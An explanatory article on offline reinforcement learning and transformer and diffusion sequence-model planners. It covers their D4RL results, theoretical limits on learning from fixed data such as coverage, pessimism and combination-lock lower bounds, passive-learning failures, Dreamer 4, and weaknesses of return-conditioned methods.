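# The Limits of Offline Reinforcement Learning and the Online Fine-Tuning of Sequence-Model Planners

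## What are offline reinforcement learning and sequence-model planners?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a robot's logs, with no further interaction. Since 2021, several groups have approached this problem with the kinds of model that generate text and images. They train a transformer or a diffusion model on recorded trajectories and let it act by continuing them or generating new ones. Such models are called sequence-model planners, though only some of them plan in the strict sense. The designers of two of them have suggested online fine-tuning as a next step, which means putting the trained model into the environment and continuing to train it on the data it collects there.

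### The basic terms

A small example carries most of the vocabulary. One-way roads join four places: from A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to the goal G, and from C to A or B. Every move costs one point until the agent reaches G. The agent's present place is the state, the road it takes is the action, and the −1 is the reward. A run from start to finish is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return: −2 for A–B–G, −3 for A–C–B–G. (Many papers discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor below 1 for each step of delay.)

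A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a certain policy from there on. The value of A is −3 for an agent that tosses a coin at every fork and −2 for one that follows the best policy. A Q-function gives the expected return from taking a certain action in a state and then following the policy. Under the coin-tossing policy, the road from A to B is worth −2 and the road from A to C is worth −4, so the agent can improve its policy by always going to B from A.

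Much of reinforcement learning improves policies in this way. The usual method, temporal-difference learning, moves the estimate for an action towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Because each estimate depends on other estimates, errors can compound and make learning unstable. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives this instability as a main reason for wanting a method that needs no value function.

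An agent that learns online chooses the actions that generate its data. If it has always gone from A to C, it can try the road from A to B and find out that it is shorter. Exploration means trying an action to learn what it does, at the risk of a worse immediate result. An offline learner cannot explore, because it has only the trajectories produced by some behaviour policy, which is often unknown. People accept this restriction where trials are expensive or dangerous, as in robotics, driving and medicine.

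### How four sequence models act

A trajectory is a sequence, like a sentence, and the four models below all learn by predicting parts of recorded trajectories. They differ in what they generate and where they use the return.

The simplest sequence-model planner is the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which represents each trajectory as a sequence of triples of return-to-go, state and action. The return-to-go is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, so it can be computed once the episode is over. A GPT-style transformer takes as input the most recent triples (20 for simulated walking robots, 30 or 50 for Atari games) and learns to predict the recorded action in each state. Training it to predict states or returns as well did not improve performance.

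To use the model, someone sets a target return. The model then outputs the kind of action that accompanied that return-to-go in that state in the recorded data. After each step, the program subtracts the latest reward from the target and appends the new state. On the road map, suppose the target at A is −2 and the record contains trips with that return. The model takes the road to B, the move earns −1, and the target becomes −2 − (−1) = −1. When rewards are positive, the target falls instead. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it starts at 3,600 and decreases as the robot earns reward. Chen and colleagues generally based the starting target on expert performance, but for the HalfCheetah robot half of that worked better because the recorded returns were low.

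They also ran a larger version of the road-map task, training the model only on 1,000 random walks of ten steps through a random graph of 20 nodes. The model came close to the shortest paths. 
Some 15.8 per cent of its paths appeared in no recorded walk and joined pieces of different walks, which is called stitching. In this test, however, the model was helped by generating its own return targets under a formula that favoured short paths, which it did not do in the main experiments.

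At about the same time, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*. It predicts the whole trajectory: states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go. Because this type of transformer works with discrete tokens, they divided each continuous quantity into bins. A trajectory of T steps, with N numbers for each state, M for each action and one for each reward, becomes T(N + M + 1) tokens, not counting returns-to-go.

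Because the model predicts states as well as actions, a program can run it forward as a simulator. It does so with beam search, which translation software uses to find a likely sentence:

1. From the current state, the program samples many possible next transitions, each with an action, a resulting state, a reward and a return-to-go. It samples them by their likelihood, which keeps the candidates close to the record.
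2. It ranks the candidate sequences by their predicted reward so far plus the predicted return-to-go, and keeps the best few.
3. It extends those by another transition, ranks again, and repeats up to a fixed horizon.
4. The agent executes the first action of the best sequence, observes the real next state, and the search starts over.

The return-to-go in step 2 is a weak point because it estimates the reward the behaviour policy would go on to earn, and the planner may do better. In AntMaze, a maze task in which a four-legged robot earns reward only at the goal, these estimates were too uninformative to guide the search, so Janner, Li and Levine replaced them with a Q-function from an ordinary value-based method.

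Diffuser, introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022), generates all the time steps of a plan together rather than from left to right. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted examples, and it can then produce a new example from pure noise. Diffuser represents a plan as a table with one column per time step, containing the state and the action. It fills the table with noise, then removes the noise over many denoising steps. A second network, trained on the same data, predicts the return of the partly denoised plan, and its gradient shows which small changes would raise that return. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the next, less noisy plan and J is the predicted return, Diffuser draws that plan from a normal distribution with mean μ + αΣ∇J(μ), where α scales the gradient's effect. After each denoising step,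 it writes the true current state back into the first column. After the last one, the agent executes the first action and plans again.

The denoising network and the return predictor are separate, so one trained Diffuser can serve several tasks. To reach a goal, the program fixes the last column as well as the first, and the model fills in the columns between them. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies the same reward guidance to legged robots. Its controller samples several plans, scores them and executes the best.

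The Decision Diffuser, from Ajay and colleagues, drops two parts of this design. It generates only states, because Ajay and colleagues argue that motor commands such as joint torques are jerky and hard for a diffusion model to predict. A small inverse-dynamics network then takes two successive states and outputs the action that leads from the first to the second. A block-pushing test supports their reasoning. With smooth position commands, generating states alone succeeded about as often as generating states with actions (87.8 and 87.3 per cent). With torques, generating states alone succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for states with actions.

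The separate return predictor goes too. During training the network sees each noisy state sequence together with the return of its trajectory, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, except that a quarter of the time the program blanks out the return. The network thus learns two estimates of the noise in a plan x: ε(x, y), given the return y, and ε(x, ∅), given nothing. To act, the program sets y to 1, the top of the scale, and denoises with

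ε(x, ∅) + ω[ε(x, y) − ε(x, ∅)].

Setting ω above 1 (Ajay and colleagues use 1.2 to 1.8) exaggerates whatever distinguishes high-return trajectories from the rest. They also halve the variance of the random noise added at each denoising step. On one Hopper dataset, the halved variance scored 111.8, compared with 107.1 for the full variance and 104.3 for no noise. Once the plan is complete, the agent passes its current state and the plan's next state to the inverse-dynamics network, executes the resulting action and plans again.

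| Model | What it generates | How the return enters | Where the action comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | the next action | as a target in the input | directly from the model |
| Trajectory Transformer | states, actions, rewards, returns-to-go | as the ranking rule in a search | first action of the best sequence |
| Diffuser | states and actions | as a gradient from a return predictor | first action of the plan |
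| Decision Diffuser | states | as a target in the input | inverse dynamics on the first two states |

A planner in the strict sense predicts the results of possible courses of action and chooses among them based on those predictions. The Trajectory Transformer does this, and its developers, Janner, Li and Levine, describe it as a simple form of model-based planning. Diffuser also qualifies, although it improves a plan by gradient steps, whereas the Trajectory Transformer compares candidate plans. The Decision Transformer is a policy conditioned on a return and does not predict the results of its actions, so it is not a planner in this sense. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction between the two transformers.

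The Decision Diffuser is hard to classify as either a strict planner or a conditioned policy. It generates a future before it acts, but it takes the desired return as an input, and nothing in the system evaluates the generated future. It is probably best described as a conditioned policy that produces an explicit plan as an intermediate step. This distinction affects exploration, because a designer could add a bonus for unfamiliar states to the objective a strict planner uses to choose actions, whereas a conditioned policy has no such objective unless someone builds one in.

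### The D4RL datasets and their score

All four models have results on *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of offline tasks. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator. The learner trains on the dataset alone, and researchers then run the finished policy in the simulator to measure its return. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the collection.

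The names of the datasets describe who produced the data. For three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the main ones are these:

- Random: a policy with random initial weights, which has learned nothing.
- Medium: a million steps from a policy that Fu and colleagues trained online with a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, and stopped early.
- Medium-replay: everything that the algorithm had stored on its way to the medium level, so that the data span many stages of competence.
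- Medium-expert: equal parts of expert and weaker data.

In a second group of tasks, Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. The human dataset has only 25 demonstrations per task. For the cloned dataset, Fu and colleagues trained an imitation policy on the demonstrations, ran it, and mixed its trajectories with the originals in equal parts. In a third group, the maze tasks, the data records trips between various places, and the learner has to join parts of several trips to reach the test goal.

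*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula for the score:

score = 100 × (average return − return of a random policy) / (return of an expert − return of a random policy).

A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, though scores can exceed 100. The random and expert returns that set this scale are the same for every dataset of a given robot, so a score of 60 means the same performance whether the policy was trained on random or expert data.

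The scale is less uniform across groups of tasks. According to *Value Memory Graph* (2022), the "expert" score of 100 for AntMaze and a set of kitchen tasks is an estimate of the highest possible score. For Adroit, it is the score of a policy that first imitated human demonstrations and then improved through online reinforcement learning, so the reference score already includes the gains from online fine-tuning.

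The label "medium" may also be misleading. Chen and colleagues and *Goal-Conditioned Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both put the medium policy at about a third of expert performance. Yet in the results that Janner, Du and colleagues list, plain imitation of the medium data scores about 43 on HalfCheetah, 53 on Hopper and 75 on Walker2d. Imitation should roughly reproduce the policy it copies, which suggests that at least the Walker2d policy was a good deal better than described.

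Ajay and colleagues compare average scores over nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. Imitation scores 51.9. Among the sequence models, the Decision Transformer scores 74.7, Diffuser 75.3, the Trajectory Transformer 78.9 and the Decision Diffuser 81.8. Conservative Q-Learning, a value-based offline method, scores 77.6, between Diffuser and the Trajectory Transformer.

### Where the question comes from

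None of the four models collected its own data in these experiments. In 2021, Chen and colleagues expected that the Decision Transformer could also help online learning, by serving as a memory for behaviour alongside a separate exploration algorithm. A year later, Ajay and colleagues wrote that their offline setting had circumvented the need for exploration, and they listed the Decision Diffuser's inability to explore or update itself online among its limitations. They suggested that future work fine-tune the model online and explore using the entropy of the state-sequence model, which is roughly how widely the futures it generates from a given state vary. They cited the Online Decision Transformer, a 2022 method that continues training a Decision Transformer on its own rollouts. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' proposal, the signal for where to explore would come from the sequence model itself.

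Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Optimizers for Efficient Planning in Offline RL*, repeated the suggestion for their Trajectory Diffuser. In this system a transformer drafts a sequence of future states, a diffusion model polishes the draft in a few denoising steps, and an inverse-dynamics network supplies the action. The aim was speed, which matters for learning online because the agent must plan before every step it records. On a single graphics processor, Huang and colleagues measured 5.43 seconds per action for the Trajectory Transformer, 4.61 for the Decision Diffuser and 0.44 for their own model. At those rates, a million steps of fresh experience, the size of one D4RL medium dataset, would take a single Decision Diffuser about 53 days and a Trajectory Diffuser about five. (Ajay and colleagues had timed the Decision Diffuser at 1.26 seconds, or about 15 days,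 and showed that reusing the previous plan shortens this further.)

Neither paper tried the fine-tuning it proposed, and neither explained how to compute the entropy that was to guide it.

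## What can a learner find that its dataset does not show?

When someone reports that an offline learner did better than its data, the claim can mean any of four things:

1. The learned policy earns more than the recorded behaviour earned on average.
2. It earns more than the best recorded trajectory.
3. It does as well as the best policy the data cover. Data cover a policy if they contain, in reasonable numbers, every move that the policy would make.
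4. It does better than every policy the data cover.

Offline learning can achieve the first three. Beating the average is easiest, because copying only the better runs is often enough. Beating every covered policy takes luck or a correct guess about unrecorded outcomes. Writers do not always distinguish these claims. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, states that no algorithm can outperform the behaviours in its dataset without further interaction. This is true if "behaviours" means covered policies, but not if it means recorded trajectories.

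### An action nobody has tried

Suppose a dataset contains many uses of action A, which always gave a reward of 0.3, and of action B, which always gave 0.5. The agent could also take action C, but nobody ever has. In one possible world C gives a reward of 1, and in another it gives 0.

Because the behaviour policy never chose C, both worlds produce the same dataset, so any learning algorithm must arrive at the same policy in both. Suppose this policy picks C with probability p and otherwise picks B, since picking A would only lower its reward. Where C gives a reward of 1, the policy falls short of the best possible result by 0.5(1 − p) on average. Where C gives 0, it falls short by 0.5p. The two losses add up to 0.5, so the larger is at least 0.25. More records of A and B would not change this, but a single online trial of C would show which world the learner is in.

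Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on how many actions the agent has left. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a dataset as compatible with a range of plausible environments, which agree on everything recorded and differ elsewhere. They want the learner to assign probabilities to these environments and update them as it acts. In the example, let q be the probability that C gives a reward of 1. An agent with one action left should take C only if q is above 1/2. An agent with K actions left can try C once and then stay with whichever of B and C is better, which beats taking B throughout if q is above 1/(K + 1). With ten actions left, trying C is therefore worthwhile if q is above 1/11, whereas a fixed policy, which cannot learn from the result, should still choose C only if q is above 1/2.

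### Joining recorded paths

The position is much better when only the combination of moves is new. Take a record of three runs:

- From X, action a1 pays 1 and leads to M. There the agent takes action b1, which pays 0, and the run ends with a return of 1.
- From X, action a2 pays 2 and ends the run.
- From Y, the agent reaches M with a reward of 0. There it takes action b2, which pays 10.

Dynamic programming, which computes values backwards from the end, handles this easily. At M the better recorded action pays 10, so M is worth 10. From X, a1 is then worth 1 + 10 = 11 and a2 is worth 2. The policy "a1, then b2" earns 11, although no recorded run from X earned more than 2 and no run from anywhere earned more than 10. (A model that picks actions by the returns that accompanied them would prefer a2 here.)

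This is pure stitching. Ni and colleagues call it a passive recombination because it draws on no new evidence. It works only if M is the same state in both runs. If the agent from Y had picked up a key on the way, and the state description left the key out, the 11 would be wrong.

### Coverage and pessimism

Theorists measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient, here written κ. For a policy π, let d(s, a) be the share of its moves that consist of taking action a in state s, usually with later moves weighted less. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the dataset that consists of the same move. Then κ is the smallest number for which

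d(s, a) ≤ κ · μ(s, a) for every state s and action a.

The three runs above contain five moves, each a fifth of the data. The best policy from X makes two moves, each half of its total, so κ = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if all moves count equally. A κ of 1 means the data match the policy's behaviour. κ rises as the moves the policy makes become rarer in the data, and it is infinite if the policy makes a move the data lack.

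A learner cannot determine κ for the optimal policy from the data alone, because κ depends on which policy is optimal. If A and B each make up half of the record in the earlier example, κ is 2 when C's reward is 0 and infinite when C's reward is 1.

A learner that picks the action with the highest recorded average can choose badly even when the data cover the best action well. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) considers a choice among actions in which the best always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 uses of the best action and one use each of ten others. Coverage of the best action is almost perfect (κ = 1.01), but there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of the other ten gave 1 on its only trial, in which case the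 learner will choose an inferior action.

A pessimistic learner avoids this error by subtracting from each action's average a penalty that shrinks as observations accumulate. Rashidinejad and colleagues use √(log(2k/δ)/2n) for an action with n observations, where k is the number of actions and δ is a small tolerated probability of error. With δ = 1/1,010, the penalty is about 0.07 for the action with 1,000 observations and 2.24 for an action with one. After the penalty, the best action scores 0.43 and the lucky one −1.24, so the learner chooses the best action.

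For problems with many steps, they subtract such a penalty, b, at each step of dynamic programming:

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the next state).

Here r̂ is the average recorded reward, γ is the discount factor, and the expectation uses the recorded frequencies of the next states. If S is the number of states and N the number of recorded transitions, the learned policy's expected shortfall from the optimal policy is at most of the order of

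√( S κ / ((1 − γ)⁵ N) ),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Halving the error bound takes four times the data, and so does a fourfold increase in κ if the bound is to stay where it was. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that every algorithm must, in the worst case, have a shortfall of at least the order of √(S(κ − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)), so better algorithms cannot remove the dependence on coverage. Their analysis carries over to any covered policy in place of the optimal one. A pessimistic learner can thus compete with the best policy the data cover without knowing in advance which one that is.

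When κ is infinite, the bound gives no guarantee. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of such results, states that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

In the untried-action example, a pessimistic learner always takes B, which guarantees 0.5 in both worlds but gives up the chance of getting 1. Most practical offline methods make roughly this trade. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the two common ways to do this: keeping the policy near the recorded actions, or lowering the value estimates of unsupported ones. Conservative Q-Learning does the latter. *ISEP* (2026) criticises treating the edge of the dataset as a rigid boundary and tries to extend value estimates to good actions that appear only sparsely in the data. That may extract more from sparse data, but it does not help distinguish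 a world where C yields 1 from one where C yields 0. Ni and colleagues see a further drawback when the agent will go on to learn online, because it may hardly ever try an action again once offline training has pushed that action's probability close to zero.

### Good coverage and too many states

The guarantee above contains S, the number of states. For an agent that sees camera images, S is far larger than any dataset, so practical systems replace the table of values with a neural network or some other function that can generalise across states. Ideally, a guarantee for these systems would depend on the complexity of that function instead of S.

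Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an offline learner can need an unlimited amount of data even when the data cover every policy and its candidate value functions are realisable, meaning that they include the true optimal one. Their environments have only two actions, and the concentrability coefficient κ, which measures coverage, is at most 16. The learner has just two candidate value functions, and the true Q-function of every policy is one of them, which is a stronger condition than realisability. Even so, any algorithm that uses fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, will lose a constant fraction of the highest possible return in at least one of these environments. Since S can be arbitrarily large, so can the required number of samples.

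Checking a candidate is harder than in ordinary supervised learning, where each example comes with the right answer. A recorded transition contains only one reward and the next state, so the learner still needs to know what that next state is worth. In a very large state space, the dataset may include a transition into a state but none out of it. The learner then has to pool information across states, and the dataset can make that misleading. In the construction by Foster and colleagues, the dataset includes states that no policy can reach. *A Tutorial* gives the example of a cleaning robot whose dataset includes scenes of the robot standing on a shelf. Spurious correlations between unreachable and reachable states leave the learner unsure how the environment works. An online agent would never encounter the unreachable states. Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage.

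The problem remains when all the data come from real policies. Under a second bound, proved for this case, the required number of samples grows either with a power of S or exponentially in κ or in the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

There are two known ways around this limit. The first is to make a stronger assumption, completeness, under which a step of dynamic programming applied to any candidate function yields another candidate. Adding a single function to the class can break this assumption. The second is to let the learner interact with the environment. If it can start from states drawn from the data distribution and try actions there, then coverage together with a class that contains every policy's Q-function is enough.

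### The price of collecting data in advance

So far we have taken the dataset's coverage as given. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask how good that coverage can be when someone must fix the logging policy before knowing anything about the environment. A hospital might require this so that it can approve the data-collection procedure in advance.

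Their proof uses a kind of combination lock. Suppose the lock has 20 positions, with two actions at each. The right action moves the agent to the next position and the wrong one ends the episode. Only the right action at the last position earns a reward. An agent that acts at random opens the lock about once in 2²⁰ episodes, or once in a million. In a thousand random episodes, the furthest it gets will typically be the tenth or eleventh position. Neither stitching nor pessimism can recover the rest of the combination from that data.

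An explorer that remembers its failures opens the lock within 21 episodes. In each episode it repeats the moves it knows to be right and then tries an action at the first unknown position. If that action fails, the other one must be right, so the explorer can fail at most 20 times.

The lock also shows why finite coverage may be of little use. Random logs cover the winning policy, since every move it needs has some chance of appearing. But κ is about 105,000, so a guarantee that scales with κ requires an enormous dataset.

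In general, Xiao and colleagues prove that a learner with passively collected data needs at least on the order of

A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²

episodes to come within ε of the optimal return, where A is the number of actions and H the length of an episode. This holds for the best logging policy anyone could fix in advance, which turns out to be uniformly random. A logger that leans towards one action does worse on locks that need the other: with a 60/40 split, the least favourable 20-step lock opens about once in 91 million episodes. For an active learner, by contrast, Steier gives a requirement of the order of SAH³/ε², which is polynomial in all three quantities.

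Even if the logging policy is already within 2ε of optimal, finding one within ε can still take exponentially many logged episodes, because the remaining improvement may depend on another specific sequence of actions. Starting fine-tuning from a strong offline policy therefore does not guarantee that passively collected data will be sufficient.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits a similar gap to work by Andrea Zanette and illustrates it with a binary tree in which the dataset misses the only good leaf. The lock illustrates the gap better because it has only about 20 states, whereas a tree of depth 20 has more than a million leaves, and without hints an online explorer would have to search them too. Xiao and colleagues point out that Zanette's lower bound concerns linear function approximation and does not carry over to a plain table of states.

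These are worst cases. Xiao and colleagues stress that offline learning is tractable when either the horizon or the number of states is small, and many real tasks give some reward along the way. But they also distrust the encouraging benchmark results, because they found that nearly all of them used data logged by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. The medium-expert datasets in D4RL come close to that description, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how a method would perform on data with poor coverage.

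### Learning from another agent's experience

In the lock example, the learner fails because its data lacks information. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner can also fail on data from which an identical learner succeeded. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two young animals saw the same scenes, but only the one that controlled their movement developed adequate vision.

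Ostrovski and colleagues trained a pair of neural networks with the same architecture on Atari games, using Double DQN, a standard method for learning Q-functions. The active network played the game, and both networks trained on the same batches of its experience in the same order. Apart from their random initial weights, the networks differed only in which one chose the actions. Training lasted 200 million steps, and the experimenters tested each network separately after every million.

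The passive network generally failed to learn adequately across a suite of 57 games. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average. They tended to agree on the value of the active network's preferred action, but agreed much less on the values of the other actions. In about 12 of the games, the passive network grossly overestimated some values, and the error grew during training.

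The likely explanation is that the passive network's errors go largely uncorrected. If the active network overrates an action, it soon takes that action, receives less reward than it predicted and lowers its estimate. The passive network overrates different actions, which the active network seldom takes, so the shared data contain little that would correct those errors.

In a second version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a network, copied it, and froze the original, which kept playing without learning. The copy then trained on the data from that play. Although the copy started with a strong policy and had unlimited data from that same policy, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

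They then looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

- **Learning from estimates.** When the passive network used the active network's value estimates as its training targets, the gap shrank only a little. The collapse also occurred when the copy learned by plain regression on the returns actually earned. It predicted those returns well and still played badly, because its estimates for rare actions were wrong. Training estimates on other estimates therefore amplifies the problem but does not cause it.
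- **Variety of actions.** The passive network did better when the active one chose more of its actions at random. Randomness in the game itself, which made the controls sometimes repeat the previous action, had no substantial effect, since it brought no new choices into the data.
- **More training.** Additional updates on the same data made the passive network worse.
- **Capacity to generalise wrongly.** When the passive network shared all but its last layer with the active one, it performed equally well.
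- **Its own experience.** When 10 to 20 per cent of the training data came from the passive network's own play, the gap shrank substantially. At 50 per cent it vanished.

The experiment used Double DQN, which contains no pessimism, so it does not show that conservative offline methods would collapse in the same way. Ostrovski and colleagues limit their conclusion to training without strong regularisation. Their networks learned from the most recent million steps, and storing more steps slowed the decline. A Decision Transformer should be less prone to this collapse because it imitates recorded actions instead of searching a learned Q-function for the highest value.

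The result distinguishes two ways new data can help in online fine-tuning. Trying an action can reveal an outcome missing from the dataset, as with action C. It can also correct a mistaken estimate, which requires data on the actions the learner itself tends to take, not those another agent tends to take.

### Generalisation and learned world models

The examples with locks and untried actions treat states and actions as unrelated entries in a table, but a neural network can learn that similar situations have similar outcomes. If action C resembles B in a relevant way, a learner may be right to expect about 0.5 from C.

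This is a fair point about the real world, but it doesn't invalidate the proof. An assumption that links C to B rules out some possible worlds before the learner looks at the data. If the assumption is correct, the learner can do better than every covered policy. But a world in which the assumption is false would have produced the same dataset.

Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, shows how far generalisation can go. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it to play Minecraft without any contact with the game, using 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors. The training had three stages:

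1. A world model learned to predict the next video frames from the previous ones and from the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. A policy learned to imitate the recorded players, and a reward model learned to recognise success at 20 tasks.
3. The policy practised inside the world model, by reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards.

Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. The agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of the episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent. It obtained a diamond in seven episodes (0.7 per cent), a task that takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. The third stage also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation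 policy, with larger gains on harder items.

The test worlds were new, so the agent generalised in a way that no table of states could. But it became better and faster at things that people had shown it how to do, which is not clear evidence that it outperformed every policy the data cover. Half of the sequences in the policy's training mixture showed players accomplishing one of the tasks. The imagined practice started from recorded situations, and a penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from what it had learned by imitation.

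In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on videos of Minecraft's ordinary Overworld and of two regions that look quite unlike it, the Nether and the End. They included recorded actions only for the Overworld. In the other two regions, the model still achieved 76 to 80 per cent of the improvement in prediction that a full set of recorded actions brings, depending on the measure of image quality. So what it had learned about the effects of actions carried over to regions where it had never seen an action labelled. It had seen video of those regions, however, and a model trained only on the Overworld predicted the Nether poorly.

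The world model also makes mistakes. Its memory is 9.6 seconds long, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change. A policy that practises only inside the model cannot discover these errors and may learn to exploit them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other embodied systems, points out that imagined experience adds the model's own coverage and prediction errors to the limits of the data. It also notes that evaluating what an agent learned this way still requires real or held-out interaction.

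Dreamer 4's predecessor, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had already reached diamonds by learning online from its own play, with no human data. Every agent trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. The comparison with Dreamer 4 is uneven because the earlier agent had simplified crafting commands and direct access to its inventory. However, it discovered how to get a diamond by itself, while Dreamer 4 had human play to learn from. Hafner and colleagues list small amounts of corrective online data among the next things to add to Dreamer 4.

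## How much of what the data allows do sequence models extract?

The limits described so far come from the data and apply to every offline learner. Models that condition on a return, such as the Decision Transformer, can also miss good policies that their data support. If such a model improves during online fine-tuning, the new data may be making up for a weakness of the method, and a better method might have gained as much from the offline data.

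### What a target return does to the policy

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, consider a return-conditioned model that has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. By Bayes' rule, its policy is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

Here β is the behaviour policy and g is the target return. P(g | s, a) is the share of recorded runs that earned exactly g after action a in state s, and P(g | s) is the same share over all actions in s. The model therefore starts from the recorded behaviour and gives more weight to actions that often preceded the target. It does not estimate the return an action could lead to if the agent then acted better than the behaviour policy.

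In the three-run record from the previous section, action a1 from X gives a reward of 1 and leads to M, where b1 gives 0 and b2 gives 10. Action a2 gives 2 and ends the run. Dynamic programming finds "a1, then b2", for a total reward of 11, although no recorded run contains both actions.

A return-conditioned model given the target 2, the best return that any run from X earned, takes a2 and gets 2, because no run earned 2 after a1. With a target of 11, the formula gives 0/0, because no run from X earned 11. A neural network will still output some action, but its training data doesn't determine which.

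Even if the network picked a1, a Decision Transformer could fail at M. The remaining target of 10 favours b2, but the model also takes the earlier steps as input, and the only recorded run that reached M from X continued with b1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where the agent had to join two kinds of recorded run. They compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, a return-conditioned method whose small feedforward network receives the current state but not the earlier steps. RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added recorded runs that left the starting area in the wrong direction, RvS failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common behaviour until it reached a state where the target was informative.

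### When a high target works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a guarantee for return-conditioned models with unlimited data. It has three conditions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded runs earn exactly the target return.
- **Near-determinism.** Each action in each state has one usual result, and the probability of any other reward or next state is at most ε.
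- **Consistency.** The target falls at each step by the reward just received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

If an episode has H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy's expected return falls short of the target by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

For ten steps, with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound is 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one run in a hundred earns the target, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the possible 10 and so guarantees nothing. In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0, and the model reaches any target that runs in the data reached. It is then optimal if the target is the optimal return and the data contain runs that earned it.

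With limited data, rare returns cause problems for sequence models even when the environment is deterministic. In one of their examples, after a good first action, each step offers a move worth 1, but the behaviour policy makes that move only one time in ten. After a bad first action, the move is worth 0.5 and the behaviour policy makes it half the time. A return of k takes k rewarded moves in a row after the good action, with probability 0.1ᵏ, and 2k after the bad action, with the higher probability 0.25ᵏ. So a moderately high target steers the model towards the bad action. Only targets above H/2, where H is the number of steps, favour the good action, because the bad one cannot reach them. With 20 steps, at most one recorded run in ten billion earns that much. Dynamic programming avoids the problem because it needs records of the individual moves rather than of a whole successful run.

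In a continuous version of this problem, the behaviour policy was a random walk and the goal was in the middle of a plane. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, most walks that reached it had lost more in the ring than they gained inside, and the return-conditioned methods never learned to earn a positive return. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, the same methods performed well, but not as well as Implicit Q-Learning, a value-based offline method.

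### Luck taken for skill

In a random environment, a high return may reflect luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe an agent with three actions, which the behaviour policy takes equally often. One action is safe and always pays 1. The other two are gambles. The first pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5, and the second never pays exactly 1.

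Suppose the target return is 1. Among the runs that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third won the gamble, so the model copies those proportions. The gamble returns −2.5 on average, so the model's average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although the safe action always returns 1. More data would not help, because the model already matches the proportions, and conditioning on a return of 1 leaves out the runs that lost the gamble.

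A Decision Transformer that Paster and colleagues trained on this problem averaged −0.02, while Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates each action's expected return, averaged the full 1. Their remedy, ESPER, groups recorded runs so that a run's group carries no information about its random outcomes. It then conditions on the group's average return, so that wins and losses from the same gamble count together. On the puzzle game 2048, where the best possible score was 1, ESPER scored 0.81, Conservative Q-Learning 0.70 and the Decision Transformer 0.57.

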